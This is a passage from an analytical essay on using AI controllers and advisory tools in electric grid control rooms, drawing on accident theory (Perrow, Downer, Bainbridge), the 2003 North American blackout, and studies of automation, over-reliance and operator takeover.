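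Boeing had tested the design by pressurizing half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, and found no major cracks. But that fuselage was new, dry and properly bonded. Both the design and the test assumed that fatigue depended mainly on the number of pressurizations, so the test could not reveal the effects of age, moisture or poor bonding.

Downer argues that epistemic accidents, unlike Perrow's normal accidents, are likely to recur in similar machines until engineers correct the false belief behind them. They are also more likely in innovative designs, where engineers have less experience. A normal accident is unlikely to happen twice in the same way, and it teaches engineers little about the parts involved.

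Distribution shift can produce accidents much like this. Suppose that a controller makes a serious error in 0.1 per cent of ordinary situations and 30 per cent of a certain kind of rare one. If the rare kind makes up 0.1 per cent of the training and test data, the overall error rate is

0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.3 ≈ 0.13 per cent

If a change in the weather or in customers' equipment raises the share of rare situations to 5 per cent, the error rate becomes

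0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 1.6 per cent

The error rate is now about twelve times as high, although the software has not changed. Every copy of the controller has the same weakness, so the accident could recur, as Downer would expect.

Engineers usually train and test grid agents in the same simulator, so a false assumption in the simulator can affect both training and testing, as Boeing's assumption did. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator uses synthetic data and does not fully represent how operators handle overloaded lines. They also mention a debate over how often switches can operate without damage. If frequent switching wears out equipment faster than the simulator allows for, tests in that simulator will not show the extra wear.

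The 2020 competition gives some evidence of distribution shift, though it is not clear-cut. Agents on one track trained on grids with 10 to 30 per cent renewable power, and the seven weeks that no agent completed all had either 27 or 32 per cent. Since 27 per cent is within the training range, some of the difficulty must have come from the conditions themselves.

Downer's idea describes the failure of a single learned controller better than Perrow's does, but it does not fit every case. Engineers already know that models can fail on unfamiliar data, so if a company never tested its controller in a cold spell, an accident during one would be ordinary negligence. An epistemic accident would require a condition that competent engineers had good reason to think irrelevant. Engineers may also learn less from such an accident than they did from the Aloha accident, which led them to change their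 theory of how cracks grow. A company can retrain a neural network on the new data without finding out which assumption was wrong.

Perrow's theory is still needed to explain how a wrong action becomes a disaster. If the controller in the busbar example leaves a line overloaded, the grid may have enough slack to cope. The outcome is much worse if the line disconnects, the power station attached to it disconnects too, and the resulting voltage change disconnects other plants.

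### Conventional controls are also hard to understand

AI is at less of a disadvantage to conventional equipment than it might seem. An engineer can read a relay's settings, but grid operators may lack the information to predict what the relay will do, as the failures in Spain and Virginia showed.

Control rooms are confusing even without AI. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reports that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, and that staff must compare the results of separate tools themselves. It lists six things staff require of a new tool, including accuracy, a clear message and the ability to take manual control. The list does not include the ability to follow the tool's internal calculations, though the report does call for transparency in tools that estimate risk.

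One advantage of a learned controller over human dispatchers is that engineers can replay its decisions. If they have saved its inputs and the exact software version, they can repeat a bad decision and change one input at a time until the controller chooses differently. They can also search for failures in advance by simulating its operation. The neural network that Dmitruka and Freivalds tested ran through 388,372 five-minute steps in 1,222 seconds. At that speed, one computer could simulate 10,000 months of operation on the small grid in just over three days. A full-sized grid would take longer, but the company could use more computers.

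Replay is therefore good for investigating a controller's reasons and useful for looking for conditions in which it fails. But 10,000 simulated months can repeat a false assumption, just as Boeing's 150,000 pressurizations did. Replay can show how an action affects the rest of the grid only if the simulator includes the other equipment and the rules it follows. A simulator built before the Virginia incident would have needed the data centres' rule about repeated voltage dips, which grid operators did not have.

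The busbar example would cause less trouble, because control-room software already simulates the loss of each important line, whether a person or a program chose the layout. The software would show that losing the first line also meant losing the power station. It would miss a further disconnection caused by a protection setting that nobody had entered into it, even if a dispatcher had chosen the layout. A learned controller adds to that danger mainly by choosing layouts that operators have never used, so they are less able to predict from experience what else might disconnect.

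## Whether AI tools can make complex interactions understandable

Engineers can also use AI to study a grid rather than run it. In Spain, dispatchers had no warning of which plants would disconnect next, and a program that warned them might have changed the outcome. Such programs could also offset some of the confusion that learned controllers add.

### Complexity as a lack of understanding

Perrow's complexity is partly a matter of what people can see and understand, and an optimist about AI can build an argument on this:

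1. An interaction is complex in Perrow's sense if it is unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible to the people running the system.
2. A tool that shows operators how a disturbance will spread, early enough for them to act, makes the interaction visible. Practice with the tool in a simulator makes it familiar.
3. The system therefore becomes more linear, although nobody has changed a single wire.
4. A linear system is outside the accident-prone quadrant even if it is tightly coupled, as a dam is.

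The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has a similar hope, though it doesn't use Perrow's vocabulary. PNNL (2026) quotes its researcher Todd Hay, who wants tools that "help turn complex information into actionable insight".

A counterargument is that an AI tool adds another component to the system. The tool can fail without anyone noticing, and operators who trust it may stop making the checks that would have caught the problem.

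A simple count of combinations supports the optimistic view. In the earlier example of a system with 50 parts, about 20 groups of three could interact unseen. A tool that revealed 18 of them would leave two. The tool would also be a 51st part, creating 1,225 new groups of three, of which about one would be hidden at the same rate. The total would therefore fall from about 20 to about three. However, this count treats the tool as an ordinary part, even though operators see the other 50 through it.

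### The North American blackout of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout affected an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, according to the official *Interim Report* (2003). It began in the Ohio territory of the utility FirstEnergy. AI played no part, but control room operators depended on two kinds of software to notice and interpret events.

FirstEnergy's alarm software alerted operators when equipment changed state or crossed a limit. The regional coordinator, MISO, had a state estimator, which combines measurements with a mathematical model to work out the condition of the whole network. MISO used the result to simulate possible equipment failures, which FirstEnergy did not routinely do.

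| Time | Software and staff | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's estimator gives a result with a large error, because it lacks the news that a line is out of service | Conditions are normal for a summer day |
| About 13:00 | An analyst corrects the error, forgets to restart the automatic five-minute runs and goes to lunch | A large FirstEnergy generator shuts down at 13:31 |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls soon after this | Voltages are already falling |
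| 14:41–14:54 | The alarm server fails, and the backup takes over the stalled program and fails too | FirstEnergy's lines are still in service |
| 15:05 | No alarm sounds | A line loaded to 44 per cent of its limit touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32–15:42 | Operators finally tell the computer staff that the alarms have stopped | Two more lines touch trees and disconnect |
| 16:04–16:06 | MISO's estimator returns to full automatic operation | A fourth line disconnects and the cascade begins |

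FirstEnergy's alarms did not work again until after the blackout, and almost an hour and a half passed before operators reported the problem to the computer staff. The system did not warn the operators that the alarm software had failed. The computer staff received automatic messages about the servers but did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08 but did not check with the operators that the alarms worked. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned to say that a shared line had briefly disconnected. The FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report, which did not match what his own tools showed.

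MISO lost time in a similar way. Someone noticed at about 14:40 that the estimator was not running, but it failed again because the model still included another line that had disconnected. An operator then mistakenly said that this line was in service. Staff confirmed the line's status by telephone about 20 minutes later, and the simulations worked again at 15:41.

From 15:05, the loss of certain other equipment would have overloaded FirstEnergy's grid. The company had about 40 minutes to respond. By 15:46 the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late.

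This case supports the optimist's view. Overgrown trees and overloaded lines were familiar dangers, and ordinary software of the time could have shown operators that the grid was no longer secure if it had been working. But the case also supports the reply. Most of FirstEnergy's measurements were still arriving correctly, so operators could have checked the readings by hand if they had known that their alarms had failed. They didn't know, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well.

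A utility can guard against a frozen program by sending it a test signal every minute and sounding a separate alarm if it doesn't respond. A program that is running but wrong is harder to catch. MISO's estimator compared its results with the measurements and reported a poor match, but a language model can answer just as fluently whether its data are fresh or an hour old.

### How a better average can hide a worse risk

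Suppose a grid gets into 100 dangerous situations, 90 of a familiar kind and 10 that combine faults in a new way. Dispatchers working alone recognize 70 per cent of the familiar situations and 40 per cent of the new ones, or 67 in all. A tool trained on past events recognizes 95 per cent of the familiar situations but only 20 per cent of the new ones, or about 87 in all.

If dispatchers come to depend entirely on the tool, the total improves by about 20. But they miss eight of the 10 new combinations, compared with six before, so the utility is less protected against system accidents.

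If dispatchers also keep making their own checks, and their mistakes are independent of the tool's, they miss only 48 per cent of the new combinations (0.6 × 0.8), or about five. The benefit in the cases Perrow cared about therefore depends on people continuing to make their own checks, which becomes harder as they lose practice.

### Tools for the control room

Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* describes SEA-IT, a tool from the National Laboratory of the Rockies that uses a language model to sort alarms by location, priority and the time available for action. It is meant to handle floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. In his example, the tool reports that several substations have stopped sending measurements and offers to restart the link. It then offers to recalculate the power flows and adjust generation. The operator answers yes or no each time.

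The same laboratory is developing eGridGPT, an assistant for control-room staff. It answers operators' questions in ordinary language by combining a language model with a digital twin, a computer copy of the grid on which it can try out actions. Choi, Jain and colleagues present the design in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (2024) and call for rigorous testing and human oversight, partly because language models can invent facts. For both tools, the public evidence appears to consist of designs and demonstrations, without measurements of how the tools affect dispatchers.

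Kroposki describes how operators think using the psychologist Gary Klein's model of rapid decisions, in which experienced people match a situation to a similar one they have seen before. This also suggests a limit, because a new combination of failures may have no close match. A tool that quickly finds the most similar past case could then mislead operators, and the simulation would matter more than the search.

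Contingency screening examines combinations of failures directly. A grid with 10,000 important elements has about 50 million possible pairs of failures. At one second per simulation, a single computer would need about 19 months to test them all. A learned model could first estimate the results and pass on the worst 1 per cent, which 1,000 computers could simulate in about eight minutes. But if the model wrongly rated a dangerous pair as harmless, the computers would not simulate it, and operators would see no sign of the mistake.

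PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) describes a tool that simulates cascading failures to find weak spots and suggest corrections, but gives no figures for the tool's speed or for the share of dangerous combinations it finds. The article calls another algorithm, trained on data from the eastern grid, 85 per cent reliable. It defines this figure as the algorithm's confidence in its own decisions, which is different from how often they are right. Experts' ratings predicted some of the algorithm's behaviour that its own scores did not.

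The laboratory's newest project, announced in July, is with Amazon Web Services. The partners plan to test "neuro-symbolic" AI on emergencies like wildfires, hurricanes and attacks. This kind of AI combines learned patterns with explicit knowledge, such as the physics of power flow. The partners have published their aims but no results. The wider programme, which PNNL (2026) launched in May, begins in a simulated control room. One reason the partners give for using AI is that data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds. Advice cannot reach a person that fast, so an advisory tool would have to reveal the danger beforehand.

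Only a few tools are in daily use. In 2025 *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* described the deployment of AI decision support in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy". California's grid operator has since put language-model agents into production to review planned equipment outages, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. The agents analyse more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, before staff start work. Analysts take around 40 hours in total to review a day's outages.

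Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the software with the grid operator, and he gives no error rates. He also reports a discussion of how to test for events that a model misses. The answer was to compare the model's output with older methods and keep people as a second line of defence. That defence weakens if reviewers look less closely after a clean report.

### One real alarm in twelve

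Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose that a tool examines 10,000 states of a grid, of which 10 are dangerous. It catches 90 per cent of the dangerous states and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

share of alarms that are real = 9 / 109 ≈ 8 per cent

The tool classifies 99 per cent of all states correctly, but only about one in 12 of its alarms is real. A program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

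A 1 per cent false alarm rate may still be tolerable. If the tool checks the grid every five minutes, it takes about 35 days to check 10,000 states, so staff get three alarms a day and can test each one in a simulator. If it watches 100 districts separately, staff get about 300 alarms a day and will probably start to ignore them. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1 per cent, nearly half the alarms would be real.

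Only one of the roughly 9,900 states without an alarm is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 before the tool was installed. Dispatchers would therefore have good reason to trust the absence of an alarm, which makes it dangerous if the tool freezes as FirstEnergy's did.

### Measured effects on operators

No published trial appears to have tested how these AI tools affect grid dispatchers' accuracy, speed or situation awareness (their grasp of the system's present state, what it means and what will happen next). The closest evidence comes from a simulated chemical plant. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, split into four groups. The first group had basic alarms, the second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, and the third had the filter and on-screen procedures.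 The fourth had the filter, the procedures and an AI tool that detected faults early, predicted their consequences and listed the steps to recover.

In the two simpler scenarios, people with the AI tool reacted and recovered faster than people who had the same tools except the AI. In one of the two, they also adjusted the plant more accurately. In the hardest scenario, where the reactor was at risk of overheating and many alarms went off, people with the AI tool acknowledged more alarms, but Amazu and colleagues found no other significant difference.

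In the same scenario, the group with the simple alarm filter made fewer serious errors than the group without it (p = 0.034). This is weak evidence for the filter, because each comparison involved about 30 tests, and one or two would fall below 0.05 by chance. With only about 20 people per group, the study could also have missed a real benefit from the AI. Still, the AI helped most where the problem was easiest, which does little to support the optimist's argument. The study was not designed to test what happens when the AI gives wrong advice.

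### Automated diagnosis

Research on automated diagnosis is further ahead in cloud software, where engineers can cause faults on purpose and so know the true cause. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 90 such cases. Three mid-range models, free to investigate without a fixed procedure, named the right component first in 65 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the set-up. The best result with a stronger model was 89 per cent. Statistical and causal methods scored 6 to 39 per cent, and random guessing scored 5.5 per cent.

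In one case, an online shop's inventory service became unreachable. It recorded no errors because it was receiving no requests, while the shopping cart that depended on it recorded hundreds. Two methods that follow fixed procedures wrongly identified the cart as the cause. A language model that could search freely found the refused connections, then confirmed that requests to the inventory service had dropped to zero. FirstEnergy's operators had similarly failed to notice that a source of information had gone silent.

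These results are still of little use for understanding normal accidents, because Bi and colleagues excluded every case with several faults. They also excluded cases with incomplete data or no visible evidence of the fault. One strong set-up answered in 45 seconds with 86 per cent accuracy, and the most accurate set-up took more than four and a half minutes. Both would have been fast enough in Ohio but too slow for the last 38 seconds in Spain. Answers also varied between attempts. A weaker model answered about a third of the cases correctly on only one or two of three attempts.

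An AI tool may also give a correct answer without evidence to support it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 cases from two systems, and the best scores were 78 and 68 per cent. In about 30 per cent of cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. A dispatcher given an unsupported answer would have to repeat the investigation to know whether it was right.

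### Trials that would decide the question

The decisive test would put working dispatchers in a simulator and give them combinations of failures that neither they nor the tool's developers had seen. Some dispatchers would use the tool and others would not. The tool would have to be wrong in some trials and freeze without warning in others.

Medical researchers have already used part of this design. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians each worked through 12 simulated emergencies, some without AI, some with information organized by AI, and some with its recommendations as well. The researchers set the system's accuracy at 75 per cent and told participants that it could make mistakes, but not how often.

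Suppose that dispatchers diagnose 40 per cent of new combinations without a tool, 70 per cent when it is right and 15 per cent when it is wrong or frozen. If it is right in a share c of cases, it helps overall when

0.70c + 0.15(1 − c) > 0.40

which means that c must be above about 45 per cent. The accuracy that counts here is accuracy on new combinations, and a tool's score on familiar faults does not reveal it.

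Such a trial would be expensive. Reliably detecting an improvement from 40 to 60 per cent would take about 100 dispatchers in each group if each handled one case, and fewer if each handled several. If dispatchers with the tool did better on new combinations, even counting the cases in which it was wrong or frozen, the optimist would have good evidence that it makes a grid less complex in Perrow's sense. If they improved only on familiar faults, the tool could still be worth buying, but it would not move the grid out of the accident-prone quadrant.

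## Whether human supervisors can take over when automation fails

Dispatchers who use an advisory tool still run the grid themselves. Once a learned controller runs part of it, they mostly watch, and their employer counts on them to take over when the controller fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that only someone already in control could do this job. Her paper drew on the process plants and aircraft of its time, but researchers on both sides of the current dispute still start from it.

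### Why taking over is hard

Bainbridge's argument has five premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps an arbitrary collection of the rest, along with the duty to watch the automation and step in.
2. Skills fade without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. An expert who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and people acquire it only by acting and seeing the results.
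3. People cannot watch for rare events. Even a highly motivated person loses effective attention after about half an hour in front of a display on which little happens.
4. A supervisor lacks a detailed picture of the present state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.
5. The automation usually hands over when something is wrong. The operator then needs unusual actions, more skill than average and less work than average.

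When automation fails, the operator has to take control at the worst moment, out of practice and with little information. An alarm can monitor the system for the operator, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators did not notice that theirs had failed.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a power station loses 10 megawatts of output every minute and a controller makes up the loss from a 100-megawatt battery, the frequency stays normal for ten minutes. Then the battery reaches its limit, and the dispatcher takes over a grid with a failing power station and no battery power to spare.

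Bainbridge also doubted that people can check a computer's decisions as it makes them. The computer works faster and weighs more factors, so a supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the owner installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the supervisor's judgement should override the computer's.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009 fits Bainbridge's argument closely. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots put the plane into a stall, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two pilots at the controls had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. But they examined more than a dozen earlier flights that had lost their speed readings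 in a similar way, and those crews had kept control. Bainbridge's premises explain why a takeover can fail but not how often, and she offered no accident statistics.

Her argument applies less to automation that often needs help, because its operators get regular practice. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. Some later critics think the whole field undervalues operators. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability, even though it makes most of their solutions work. California's dispatchers, who improvised through the shortages of 2000 and 2001, are a good example, but they were running the grid by hand all day and so were already in practice.

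### What is new when the automation learns

Mica Endsley, an American engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, extended the argument to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). Norway's offshore safety regulator presented her list in Havtil's *Five AI paradoxes*. In short, her ironies are:

- AI is still not very intelligent.
- The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people can understand it.
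- The more capable it is, the worse people become at making up for its shortcomings.
- The more intelligent it is, the harder it is to see its limits and biases, and so to decide when to use it.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it.

The first item is the most out of date, because AI has improved a great deal since 2023. The other items don't depend on it, and better AI would make them worse.

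For infrastructure, one of the most important differences between neural networks and older automation seems to be that a neural network may not hand over control when it fails. The autopilot of Flight 447 disconnected with a warning when its speed readings became unreliable. A neural network produces an output for any input, including one unlike anything in its training data, so it may keep issuing bad commands. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and engineers have to add separate checks to make a learned controller do so.

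The other difference is that retraining can make an operator's experience out of date. Suppose a dispatcher has noticed over two winters that the controller keeps too little generation in reserve on the first cold evening, and has learned to add 200 megawatts. If engineers correct the error by retraining the controller in the spring, the extra 200 megawatts is wasted. If the new version instead makes a similar error on windy mornings, the dispatcher has no reason to expect it.

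### What a person has time to catch

A takeover can work only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done

Protection systems act in about a tenth of a second, and a learned controller may act every few seconds. A person needs minutes to work out what is wrong, and perhaps 15 to 30 minutes to get a full picture, by Bainbridge's figure. The table applies these times to cases from earlier sections.

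| Failure | Time available | Could a person prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of 1,000 megawatts on a 60,000-megawatt grid | About 4 seconds before automatic blackouts begin, if nothing responds | No |
| The final cascade in Spain | 38 seconds | No |
| Two controllers overcorrect the same voltage every 5 seconds | About 45 seconds for a 1-volt swing to exceed 20 volts | Hardly |
| Insecure lines in Ohio | About 40 minutes | Yes, with working alarms |
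| Tomorrow's demand forecast is too low | Hours | Yes |

The 45 seconds come from the earlier example, in which each swing was 1.4 times as large as the last, since nine steps make the swing about 21 times as large.

Requiring a person's approval doesn't avoid the problem. A controller that acts every four seconds takes 900 actions an hour. A dispatcher who needs two minutes to check an action can check 30 an hour, or one in every 30. Dispatch software that runs every five minutes produces 12 results an hour, so the dispatcher has time to check each one.

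Even then, approval can prevent only some of Leveson's four types of unsafe control action. A dispatcher who knows that a crew is repairing a line can refuse a command to discharge a battery into it, because he has information that the controller lacks. He can also reject a switching command that a separate simulation shows to be dangerous. But if the controller wrongly does nothing, he has no proposal to refuse. And if a command is already late, like the tap change on the street with rooftop solar, waiting for approval delays it further.

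Harmful proposals may also be too rare to keep anyone alert. At 12 proposals an hour, a dispatcher sees 144 in a 12-hour shift. If one in 1,000 is harmful, he sees one about every seven shifts, after approving hundreds of good ones.

### Does more automation make takeover worse?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked automation as higher if it did more of a given task, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing actions and carrying them out. For each experiment, they calculated how closely the ranking of performance followed the ranking of automation:

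tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three degrees of automation make three pairs. If more automation goes with better performance in two pairs and worse performance in one, tau is 1/3. (The formula is slightly different when conditions tie.)

More automation usually went with better routine performance, with an average rank correlation (tau) of +0.51 across 16 studies. But it tended to go with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, with an average tau of −0.34 across nine studies. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (tau = −0.29). Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

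The pattern was much stronger in the six studies that compared automation that only informs people with automation that also chooses actions. Tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, but only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown. Tau also measures how consistently performance changed, not by how much. The difference between these two kinds of automation is close to the boundary between advice and control, so the result would be an important warning for grid operators if the evidence were stronger.

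The main critics are Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms. Their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment", listed simulator studies going back to 1997. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they object that only four of the meta-analysis's 18 studies had participants other than students. Of those four, only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and its tau was zero. They cite Perrow for the view that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and infer that results from simple laboratory tasks can't predict behaviour in a complex plant.

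Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews worked through procedures in a full nuclear simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation, and had to deal with a relief valve that failed to close. With more automation, their workload and handling of the fault didn't change significantly, and their situation awareness improved.

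Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections:

- The valve failed, but the computer support went on working. Good support should help people deal with a broken valve.
- The awareness test asked which readings were important. Knowing that a valve's position matters is different from knowing whether the valve is open.
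- The crews themselves reported feeling more out of touch at higher degrees of automation, and the study gave this little weight.
- Only eight crews took part, which may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the fault.

The objection about sample size is serious, because with eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion. Endsley later sided mostly with Wickens, though she accepted a stuck valve as a realistic test. She added that every scenario contained a stuck valve, so the crews can hardly have been surprised after the first.

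Wickens and his colleagues make the stronger argument about takeover, because an experiment in which the automation never fails cannot show how people cope when it does. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the evidence of harm comes almost entirely from students, who had hours of practice at most. Their result still matters for infrastructure, since operators often have to deal with broken equipment while the automation works. The question remains open for takeover by experts, as Wickens and his colleagues acknowledge.

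Neither side has run many tests of the kind of failure Perrow described. Dina Kanaan and Birsen Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving in 2024 and found only two in which the automation failed because of its connections to other parts, such as a faulty sensor that gave it wrong data. In most of the others, the automation entered an unexpected mode or stopped. Participants know something is wrong when the automation stops, but supervisors may get no such signal in a system accident.

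Even if the trade-off holds for experts, an owner may sensibly accept it. Suppose that a higher degree of automation saves $400,000 a year but adds $40 million to the cost of each failure. The automation pays for itself if it fails less than once every 100 years on average. But the owner would need about 300 system-years without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that failures are that rare.

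### Over-reliance and loss of skill

The recent experiments on these premises come from medicine and software, so they apply only partly to control rooms. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and let them consult a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the model's advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent on diagnosis, compared with 85 per cent for the others. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. A warning to check the advice therefore doesn't seem to be enough, though the doctors were working on written cases under time pressure.

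The same year, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the clinics introduced the AI and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The doctors were experienced, which makes the drop more worrying. But the study was observational, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the drop.

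A study of programmers gives some evidence about people who never had the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a later test without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, the skill supervisors most need when they take over. Some people who used the AI to ask for explanations did well, so the loss depends partly on how people use it. Bainbridge worried that the automation of her day was "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

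### Practice, training and shared tasks

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A grid dispatcher could plan reserves for an hour without the AI's recommendation, then compare the two plans. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. This suggests that dispatchers would gain more from practising diagnosis than from practising switching. Occasional practice may still not be enough, since the Polish doctors went on doing some examinations without AI.

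Operators can use simulators to practise handling failures that are too rare or dangerous to rehearse on the real system. Elin Bahner and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 24 people running a simulated process plant with an automated diagnostic aid. Those who had experienced failures of the aid in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still incompletely. For unforeseen combinations of failures, Bainbridge proposed teaching general strategies, partly by simulating rare events known only to the trainer. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

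Better displays might also help. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components. They failed to reproduce the benefit when the automation carried out procedures by itself, which is closer to how a learned grid controller works.

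With adaptive allocation, tasks alternate between person and machine. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in 1996 on people who flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, all the participants were poor at noticing when the system missed a fault. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants who had never taken over the task.

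This is encouraging because it took only ten minutes, but it was a laboratory task and the test ended soon after. Bainbridge pointed out that people need time to switch from monitoring to control, and must know which tasks the computer is handling at each moment. If software controls the timing of the switch, it could hand a task to a dispatcher just as the grid becomes unstable. Scheduling the return of tasks for calm periods avoids this. The more ambitious designs also need new tests, and a report for the NRC on adaptive automation lists where the regulator's guidance for reviewing control rooms needs improvement.

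### Designs that do not wait for a person

None of these remedies helps with a failure that lasts seconds. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to such failures, however expensive. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process, a position close to Perrow's recommendation.

Such designs can work well when a simple action is nearly always safe. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a system that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up if it is about to hit the ground, and the US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. A power grid has no equivalent manoeuvre, because shutting it down would cause the blackout that operators are trying to prevent. The closest substitute is to return the equipment to conventional settings automatically and hold the grid steady while people work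 out what happened.

Keeping a system steady while people take over requires spare capacity. If a learned controller leaves a grid 300 megawatts short and dispatchers need 20 minutes to understand the problem and start other power stations, a battery must supply 300 × 20/60 = 100 megawatt-hours in the meantime. In Perrow's terms, the battery loosens the coupling enough to give dispatchers time to intervene.

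The conventional controls must also handle whatever state the learned controller leaves the system in. Suppose a line can carry 160 megawatts and its load is rising by 1 megawatt a minute. A controller that corrects the flow every five seconds can safely run the line at 158 megawatts. If that controller fails and the conventional system takes five minutes to respond, the load reaches 163. To prevent an overload if it fails, the controller would have to keep the line at or below 155, so an owner who installed it to carry more power on existing lines would lose some of the added capacity.

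## Whether AI backup layers prevent accidents or add new ones

A utility could back up a learned controller with a conventional control system that takes over if the controller fails. It could also add other layers, such as a second learned controller or an AI monitor that blocks bad commands. Engineers call this redundancy and depend on it wherever a failure could kill people, but Perrow thought it could also cause accidents.

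### Why engineers add backups

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build a reliable computer from unreliable vacuum tubes. In his design, several identical machines do the same calculation, and the system uses the majority's answer. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, credits him with realizing that a system with backups can be more reliable than any of its parts.

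Redundancy also lets engineers claim levels of reliability they could never show by testing. US aviation regulators want each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. But if two independent systems each fail once in 32,000 hours, they will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. A manufacturer can measure a rate of one failure in 32,000 hours by running a few dozen units for several months.

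This multiplication is valid only if the systems fail independently. A Boeing 747 can fly relatively safely on one of its four engines, and the industry thought a failure of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. On 24 June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four. The engines restarted only after the aircraft had descended out of the cloud. Backup software can fail in the same way. In 1996 a guidance computer on the Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup both shut down because their software could not handle a large number. The rocket veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight and broke up.

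### The Fermi reactor

Perrow also objected that an added safety feature can itself start an accident. One of his examples is Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, someone worried late in the design that molten fuel from a damaged core would collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. The designers added six metal guides to spread the fuel out and covered them with thin liners of zirconium, which has a high melting point.

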